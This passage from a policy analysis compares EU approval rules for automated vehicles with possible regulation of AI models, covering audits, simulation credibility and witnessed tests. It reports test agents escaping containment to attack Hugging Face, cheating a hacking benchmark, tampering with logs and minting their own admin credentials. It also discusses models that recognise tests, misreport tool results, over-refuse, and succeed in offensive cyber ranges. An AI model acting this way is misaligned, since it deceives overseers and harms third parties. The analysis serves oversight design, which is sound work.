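| Signed declaration | A legal duty, in California, to follow the framework | A declaration on which an approval depends |
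| Spot checks | Reviews by outside evaluators on negotiated terms | An auditor who can choose any record |
| Certificate for at most three years | Voluntary reviews, some meant to recur | A fixed consequence if a review goes badly |
| Regular internal audits | Oversight by a safety committee of the board at some companies | A common rule on how often to audit, and what |
| Duties passed to suppliers | Contracts with cloud hosts, data suppliers and testing firms | Agreed safety requirements for those firms |
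| Auditor competence | Experience of testing models | A recognised qualification |
| Confidential material inspected on site | On-site work by invited evaluators | A right to see the material |

Most of what this audit needs exists in some form, but AI developers control more of it than carmakers do. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" in its safety framework can hardly break that promise, so an audit that only checks whether the company followed its framework would reward vague drafting. An authority could prevent this by listing the processes every framework must contain, as the vehicle rules do for safety management systems.

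California's approach leaves more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

### What outside reviewers have examined

Most outside reviews before 2026 tested a model rather than the company behind it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside testers early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. The testers included the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Their tests could show what o3 could do, but not how OpenAI would have responded to a bad result.

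METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, came closer to a process audit in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covers companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly rather than tied to releases. This resembles the vehicle certificate, except that participation was voluntary and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

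A more revealing review followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the review, which was carried out by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

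Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, a hacking test, in less than four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

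Six days of access to internal records therefore changed the public picture of the incident considerably. The reviewers also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they were studying what the agents did, whereas an auditor of safety management would have concentrated on the people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes, for example, a model that came across a signing key left over from other agents' work and used it to give itself a new administrator login. An auditor would want to know who was responsible for finding and revoking such keys, who heard about the warning signs, and whether any of those people could stop the tests. The auditor could also fairly ask how many similar warnings had come to nothing, since warnings look clearer after an accident.

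### Why this pillar transfers most readily

Companies in different industries all need to track faults, train staff and decide who may approve a release, so auditors already know how to examine such things. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. It found that governments do more of the auditing themselves when information is sensitive, claims are expensive to verify, the risk is uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, but suggests that private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, which are well established elsewhere. It describes who audits what in each industry but doesn't measure which regimes work best.

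The audit also avoids some difficulties in defining the approved system. Auditors don't need a complete list of what people will do with a model, or a number for the acceptable risk of catastrophe. The audit can stay useful when the developer replaces the model, provided the organisation hasn't changed much.

More importantly, the audit can cover models that the public never uses. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main driver of the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. An audit of how the company tests and contains its models could have covered that prototype, whereas a review of only the products submitted for approval would have missed it.

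Three years is probably too long for an AI certificate, though. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had assigned its Preparedness team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said it had strong research leaders for each area, all reporting to its head of safety. Under the vehicle rules, a manufacturer would have to tell the authority about a reorganisation that affected its certificate, and the authority would decide whether to check again. This duty would help an AI authority more than a shorter expiry date, because the authority would learn of the change from the company and could compare the old and new arrangements while staff still remembered both.

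### Missing standards and the limits of a good process

Vehicle auditors must show that they are competent in two standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. Auditors must also be able to connect both standards to the cybersecurity rules. An authority can ask for qualifications or training records in these subjects, and two auditors who examine the same company will at least start from the same concepts.

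Most of the worrying failures of an AI model, like the case of the pedestrian in the fog, happen without a fault. A model that explains how to make a poison has no broken part. Engineers can prepare for a dead sensor by installing a second one, and an auditor can check that they did. To prepare for failures without a fault, engineers need to know which conditions cause them, and AI developers often don't. The auditor has to judge whether the developer searched hard enough for those conditions, and there is no mature standard for how much searching is enough.

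ISO/IEC 42001 covers how any organisation manages AI, but it sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. It helps readers judge how free an evaluator was, but not the quality of the developer's safety work. OpenAI said in November 2026 that there were no standards for evaluators who work inside a company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

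An AI authority would therefore need many auditors and would have to rely more on their individual judgement. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of employees for AI audits in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, though they call their figures rough. They advise auditors to specialise in one or two subfields. An auditor who can assess controls on biological risk may be poor at assessing whether a test environment can contain an agent that is trying to escape.

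A competent auditor who finds everything in order learns only that the company works carefully. A developer can run every evaluation it promised and still miss an ability that nobody thought to test. The EU rules account for this by making the certificate only a precondition for approval. The authority separately assesses the vehicle's safety with its own tests, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval. AI authorities would have weaker tests, so they would be tempted to accept a good audit in place of evidence about the model.

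A failed audit is more informative than a successful one. Much of the evidence in the other pillars comes from the developer's own staff. If an auditor finds that they dropped inconvenient test results or changed a threshold after a model had crossed it, the authority has reason to doubt the rest of the application. A successful audit makes the developer's test results more believable, but it can't make up for tests the developer never ran.

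### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also needs people inside the company who can explain what the documents leave out. In early October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had fired safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In the letter, they write that they don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. They call the investigation unprecedented and say internal policies were still taking shape while it was under way. They deny leaking concerns about a new OpenAI model to the press. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because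 of how he communicated with METR.

Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied this and called the reasons a pretext. OpenAI told Wang she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to the executive within minutes.

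OpenAI disputes this version. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including bringing in outside safety auditors.

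OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment to NPR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by a supporter of AI whistleblowers, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three, but the case is still useful to audit designers because both accounts describe a failure that proper rules could have prevented.

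If OpenAI is right, employees mishandled sensitive information, at least partly while working with an outside reviewer. Clear rules on what a reviewer may see, and a secure way to show it, would have left less to their discretion. If the researchers are right, a company can punish people for talking to a reviewer it invited, and the next reviewer will get more guarded answers. Employees may become guarded with reviewers even if OpenAI is right, since they can't see the evidence and don't know what they're allowed to share. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

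### Access on the developer's terms

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR or to narrow outside access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists four organisations that would assess the company from within: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR's work with OpenAI therefore continued, but with narrower access than Altman had promised.

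Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can request more, but OpenAI decides what to grant, and Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

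The other assignments are also specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). All four projects concern models and the systems that monitor them, so none is an audit of how the whole company manages safety.

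The restrictions on talking to staff would trouble a process auditor most. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

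Some limits are reasonable because Slack messages may contain personal matters and trade secrets, and a careless evaluator could leak details of a model's most dangerous abilities. But a worried employee can't approach Apollo's evaluators in confidence if they must first tell the employer. The vehicle rules cover documents and inspections in detail but give no procedure for interviewing staff in private, perhaps because inspectors can crash-test a car without its engineers' cooperation.

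An AI authority would have to add that procedure. Its auditors should choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without a manager present, and staff should be free to answer any question within the audit's scope. A written policy could name the few kinds of material, such as model weights, that staff may show only in a secure room. The developer would also have to notify the authority promptly when it fires or reassigns an employee who has been helping the auditors, and give its specific reasons in confidence. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have shown its evidence to the authority without publishing it, and the three researchers could have responded to that evidence.

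## Testing in simulation and showing that the simulation can be trusted

Besides the audit, the authority needs evidence of how the system behaves, and most of the test cases come from simulation. A manufacturer can simulate another car cutting in after every software change, or a child in front of the car, without putting anyone at risk. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the gap between simulation and reality carries its own risk. They recommend returning to real-world conditions in stages while improving both the simulator and the system.

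Simulations differ in how much of the real car they contain. Engineers can run the driving software alone on ordinary computers, connect the car's actual control unit to a simulated world, or put a whole vehicle on a test bed or track and add artificial traffic. Each real component removes a source of error but makes the test slower and more expensive. The parts that remain virtual need checking, and Op den Camp and de Gelder include the models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings among these parts.

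### The EU credibility assessment

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a manufacturer that relies on simulated results must show that the simulation represents the real world well enough for that use. This credibility assessment covers five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it. A simulator with no model of rain can't support claims about wet roads.
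- **Accuracy:** how closely its results match measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound. A program can match ten measurements by luck and still contain an error that spoils the eleventh.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits this ADS and its operating domain.

The assessment defines the driving conditions for which the authority will accept simulated evidence. A simulator might qualify for dry motorways but not for city streets in snow.

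The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook". The manufacturer also stores every version of the simulation that produced data for the approval and records which version and settings produced each result. It describes the real-world data it used to adjust and check the simulation, including any gaps and sensor noise. If the simulation involves chance, for example because virtual drivers react at random, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to rerun any case exactly.

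Verification checks whether the program does what its designers intended. Engineers look for coding mistakes, estimate rounding errors, and search for combinations of inputs that produce nonsensical results, such as a car that speeds up while braking.

Sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that affect the result most. For example, the EU's cut-in formula gives a gap of about 27 metres at a closing speed of 60 km/h. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the simulated ones, the car needs about 2.6 metres more. If the car takes 10% longer to begin braking, it needs only 17 centimetres more. The manufacturer should therefore measure the brakes with particular care.

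Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as the moment when braking begins, and sets the required level of agreement. Its validation scenarios must cover as much of the relevant operating domain as possible. The manufacturer can validate a sensor model separately or test the sensors, vehicle and surroundings together. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

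The manufacturer also estimates the remaining uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculates how far this could shift the result. It should separate natural variation, such as differences in road grip, from uncertainty that more measurement could reduce. It then adds a safety margin that reflects the total uncertainty. If simulated stopping distances could be wrong by a metre, a run in which the car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian shouldn't count as a pass.

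The rules don't specify how close the agreement must be or how large a margin to use. The manufacturer has to justify both. UN experts were still discussing such questions in May 2026, at a workshop on using virtual testing more widely in vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists safety margins and credibility levels among the points they needed to agree on.

EU approval may not rest solely on computer simulations, however good they are. The authority must also conduct or witness tests on the track and the road. The amendments the European Commission adopted in March 2026 left the credibility assessment unchanged. The UN rules may give simulation a larger role. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Commission proposed wording in April 2026 that would allow virtual tests to be used to confirm a manufacturer's claims, if the tests stay within the simulation's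 scope and capability.

### Four kinds of simulated evidence for AI models

AI developers have four main substitutes for real use: benchmarks, simulated users, artificial environments for agents, and replayed past usage. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a model that answers single questions well may still make mistakes in the twentieth message of a confused conversation.

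The vehicle rules distinguish open-loop tests, in which recorded traffic does not respond to the car, from closed-loop tests, in which simulated traffic does. Replayed usage is an open-loop test. The developer takes a real conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. The user's message is real, but the user can't react to the new answer. The closed-loop equivalent uses a simulated user who can react. This is usually another language model told to play a customer, so its messages may be less realistic.

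In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, all with the same AI customer-service agent. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers supplied more details at the start and complained less. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. The people were also playing a role, so real customers may differ even more from simulated ones.

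The scoring method needs validation too. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. The benchmark checks for one exact final state of the company's database, but a customer may be satisfied with another solution or with a properly explained refusal.

Simulated users can also give nearly the right average for the wrong reasons. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time overall with simulated customers. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the average gap between tasks of equal difficulty was 15.1 percentage points. Where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Where it had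 always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this second difference, because each task had only five attempts, and an agent that really succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five.

The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Under the EU approach, an authority might accept this simulator's results as evidence about some customers but not others.

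To test an agent, the developer must also simulate the files, programs and websites it works with. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A language model acted as the simulator, inventing the tools' responses, and a judge model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator was given extra information such as the original session and a copy of the code from that time. However, GPT-5.4 played both roles, so the judge may have missed errors typical of that model.

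Unlike simulated vehicle crashes, agent tests can also cause real harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Developers therefore have to balance realism against containment, since a test environment without internet access is safer but less realistic.

### Predictions compared with behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues also used replayed conversations to forecast how OpenAI's GPT-5 models would behave after release. They sampled ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next answer in each. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader assessed the new model's answers to users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

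The table gives five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
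| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Nineteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four of the real rate. The exception was the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The errors tended to make the model look safer than it was. Twelve forecasts were too low and seven were too high, but the high ones were all within a factor of 1.5.

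In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven.

On average, replay was no better at forecasting the rates themselves than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. That assumption gave the better forecast in nine of the 20 categories. But replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An authority most needs to know about these categories, but it can't identify them beforehand.

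The team looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. A perfect replay would have matched the rates in real use, apart from chance, but some rates were far off. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay ran on different software from the live service, a mismatch it has since corrected. Using conversations with an older model mattered less. Without the software problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

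The timing of forecasts also matters for an approval. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the results. That is reasonable for research, but an authority should accept only forecasts that the developer submits before release.

### A worked example of the credibility checks

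The hypothetical chat service discussed earlier handles a million medical conversations a day and is allowed at most one serious harmful output per 10 million conversations. Its developer wants to replace the model and offers replayed conversations with the old model as evidence. An authority that applied the EU's five properties might reach these findings.

| Property | Finding for the replay |
|---|---|
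| Capability | It can estimate how often the next answer goes wrong in ordinary use, but can't reproduce an attacker who adapts over six weeks |
| Accuracy | The developer's past forecasts show the typical and the worst error |
| Correctness | The old model should produce the same failure rates in replay as it did in use |
| Usability | Staff need training in sampling, and doctors must check a share of the medical grades |
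| Fitness for purpose | It covers the ten approved languages, but not a tool that the old model never had |

The developer's records would include the sampled conversations, the configuration identifier, the grader version and every answer. The developer must store the answers because a hosted model may respond differently to the same message even with identical settings, so the exact rerun that the vehicle rules require may be impossible.

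The developer can begin verification before the new model is finished by checking whether the old model's failure rates in replay match those in use. If they don't, something is wrong with the replay or the grading, and the developer can look for the fault. For the sensitivity analysis, the developer changes one thing at a time, such as the grader or the weeks the conversations come from. The choice of weeks could matter a good deal, since Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models.

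The safety margin can come from the developer's past forecasting errors. Suppose they resemble those for GPT-5.4, where multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 categories. With that margin, the replay has to show that serious medical failures occur in fewer than one in 40 million conversations. As with driving hours, 95% confidence requires about three times that many conversations without a failure, or 120 million. The service takes four months to handle that many medical conversations. The grader would also have to catch nearly every serious failure.

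Williams and colleagues suggest reducing such numbers by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. If every serious failure occurred in the 1% of medical conversations that mention doses, 1.2 million replays of those conversations would be enough. But the developer would have to show that failures don't occur elsewhere, which is almost as hard as the original task.

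The authority could reasonably accept the replay as evidence about common problems, such as false claims to have finished a task. It should not accept a replay of a million or so conversations as proof that the service meets the medical limit. The replay would also provide little evidence about whether the service helps with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, because ordinary conversations contain few serious attempts to get such help.

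### Volkswagen and the recognition of tests

Even a realistic test misleads the authority if the system detects it and behaves differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In official laboratory tests, a car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers while instruments measured its exhaust. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on, then reduced them in normal driving.

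In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made on American roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted to the US authorities that it had deliberately installed the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

American and European law already prohibited such software, so a ban had not been enough. EU regulators had started developing a road test before the scandal and gave it binding limits afterwards. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides while driving on public roads with measuring equipment attached. Regulators first set this limit at 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later lowered it to 1.43 times, which still leaves room for measurement error. They kept the laboratory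 test because it is easier to repeat.

Volkswagen cheated in a physical test, so testing a real vehicle doesn't solve this problem by itself. The road measurements worked because the car was driving much as it would for any owner.

Language models can also distinguish tests from real use without being trained to. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked which were tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional test sessions and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so while working.

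The team therefore also examined the model's written reasoning. In evaluations that look for misconduct such as scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so these figures could be too low. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate in real use, within a factor of 2.6.

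A test result can be badly wrong if the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour will then be 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Applicants should therefore have to report, with each result, how often the model can recognise that test. Tests by government institutes need the same check, because a model may recognise those too.

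### Why a hosted model has no independent physical test

If a simulated car stops in 20 metres and measurements show that the real one takes 24, the simulation is wrong. The real distance depends on tyres, brakes and asphalt, so a mistake in the simulator's code can't affect it. A hosted model has no such physical counterpart, since in both testing and real use a server receives data and returns an answer.

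The test and the check on it can easily share the same errors, because language models may simulate the user, supply the tool responses and grade the result. If these models are closely related to the model under test, they may all overlook the same problem. The developer usually runs the server as well, so an authority can't be sure from the answers alone which configuration produced them, whereas inspectors at a test track can examine the car.

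An authority therefore needs evidence from people and real use to check the software. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. An authority could also replay conversations that the developer didn't choose. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to expose a developer's forecast that is wrong by a factor of 20, but not by a factor of two.

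## Tests witnessed by the authority and trials in real use

Manufacturers run their own simulations, but the authority controls much more of the physical testing. Under the European Commission's rules, as adopted in 2022, the manufacturer declares the limits within which its ADS works. The authority then picks combinations of test conditions within those limits, such as the vehicle's speed, the type and position of an obstacle, and the curve of the lane. It records its choices so that others can repeat the tests. The rules also list a minimum set of tests that the authority must conduct or witness if they fall within the operating domain, and the authority can ask for more.

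### On the track and on the road

Inspectors test lane keeping, lane changes, obstacles and cut-ins on a track, and junctions, roundabouts and traffic signs on public roads. The lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes and includes a lead vehicle that swerves and another that drives close alongside. In the obstacle tests, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. Some cut-ins must be so tight that a crash is unavoidable, presumably to check whether the ADS still brakes to soften the impact.

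Inspectors also test for overreaction. The ADS must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch, and it must not keep blocking the lane with unnecessary safety stops. Tests of an AI service should likewise include harmless requests that look like dangerous ones. A model that refused every question about medicines would never recommend a fatal dose, but it would also refuse to help a parent asking how to treat a child's fever.

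In another group of tests, inspectors inject faults. They feed false signals to a single unit, such as a sensor, to imitate an internal failure, and check whether the vehicle reacts as the manufacturer's hazard analysis predicted. They also test situations such as a lost connection or an absent remote operator. If the manufacturer has to modify the ADS for a test, for example by changing its map data, it must document the change and show that the change doesn't affect the result.

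Inspectors could test an AI service in much the same way. They could switch off the output filter during a conversation, plant false instructions on a web page the model will read, or leave an agent waiting for a human approval that never comes. The developer would write down beforehand what the service should do in each case. A wrong prediction would mean that the developer doesn't fully understand its own safeguards, even if nothing dangerous happened.

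### How the cut-in rule covers untested speeds

In a cut-in, the ADS must avoid a crash if the time to collision is at least v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2. This formula follows from the physics of braking. A car closing on another at speed v and braking at a constant rate β needs a distance of v²/(2β) to lose that speed. Dividing by v gives a time to collision of v/(2β). The gap also shrinks at full speed for the ρ seconds before the brakes start to act, which adds ρ. The brakes then take τ seconds to reach full force. If the force builds up evenly, the effect is almost the same as waiting τ/2 and then braking fully.

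At a closing speed of 60 km/h and full braking of 6 m/s², the three terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to the 1.64 seconds given earlier. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the rules assume gentler braking of 2.4 m/s², because harder braking would throw people over. Each gap in the table is the corresponding time multiplied by the closing speed.

| Closing speed | Belted passengers: time and gap | Standing passengers: time and gap |
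|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s, 4.0 m | 1.32 s, 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s, 13.1 m | 2.47 s, 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s, 27.3 m | 3.63 s, 60.5 m |

A robotaxi must avoid a car that cuts in 40 metres ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h, but a shuttle with standing passengers does not have to.

The formula sets a requirement for every closing speed, including untested ones, and lets inspectors predict how a particular car will perform at those speeds. Suppose they find that a robotaxi can avoid a crash if the time to collision is at least 1.08 seconds at 40 km/h and at least 1.50 seconds at 60 km/h, both better than required. With the same brakes and the same delay, the time a car needs rises linearly with speed, so this one should need 1.29 seconds at 50 km/h. The limit there is 1.41 seconds, so it should pass. The inspectors can check the prediction with one more test. If the car needs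 1.6 seconds, it fails, and the cause is probably something other than the brakes.

This reasoning covers braking but not perception. The straight line assumes that the ADS notices the other vehicle equally quickly each time, but nobody can calculate from a formula how long a camera will take to recognise a motorcycle at dusk. The rules therefore call for tests with cars, motorcycles and bicycles under different environmental conditions. The manufacturer also has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions, and much of that evidence has to come from simulation and analysis.

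### What could serve as a proving ground for a model

On a test track, inspectors can run the real car, choose the conditions and keep everyone else out. The closest equivalent for a frontier model is a test by a government institute before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

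Such a body needs experienced staff who stay. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news website The Information reported in October that the US government planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. If a few people hold most of the testing experience, such a move could affect how well the centre tests the next model.

Private specialists such as the security company Irregular also test models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used three sets of tests. The first contained narrow tasks, such as exploiting one vulnerability. The second required the model to plan and carry out a whole attack and recover from its mistakes. The third, FrontierCyber, required it to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The progression is similar to testing a vehicle's brake and then the whole car. An authority could use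 such a company as its technical service, provided the authority chose the tasks and one of its staff watched the tests.

Neither kind of test shows how much a model helps a person. To measure that, evaluators need a human-uplift trial, in which they assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare the results. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory task with only textbooks and a search engine, and two succeed. Of another 20 who also have the model, six succeed. The success rate has tripled, but if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand trials. Small trials can therefore miss a serious effect, and an authority shouldn't accept "no significant uplift" without asking how large an effect would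 have to be for the trial to detect it.

Evaluators can't ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they need a harmless task that demands the same skills. Vehicle testers similarly can't endanger real pedestrians, so the EU rules let them use soft dummies, provided the dummies share the characteristics of real people that are relevant to the sensors. But it is much easier to check that a dummy reflects radar like a person than to show that growing a harmless organism is as difficult as growing a dangerous one.

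### The UK institute's December 2026 cyber tests

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) about this range on 1 December.

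*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as an imitation of a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems in separate parts of the network. A security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems.

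EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure problem stopping the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

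The conditions of the test affect how much an authority could conclude from it.

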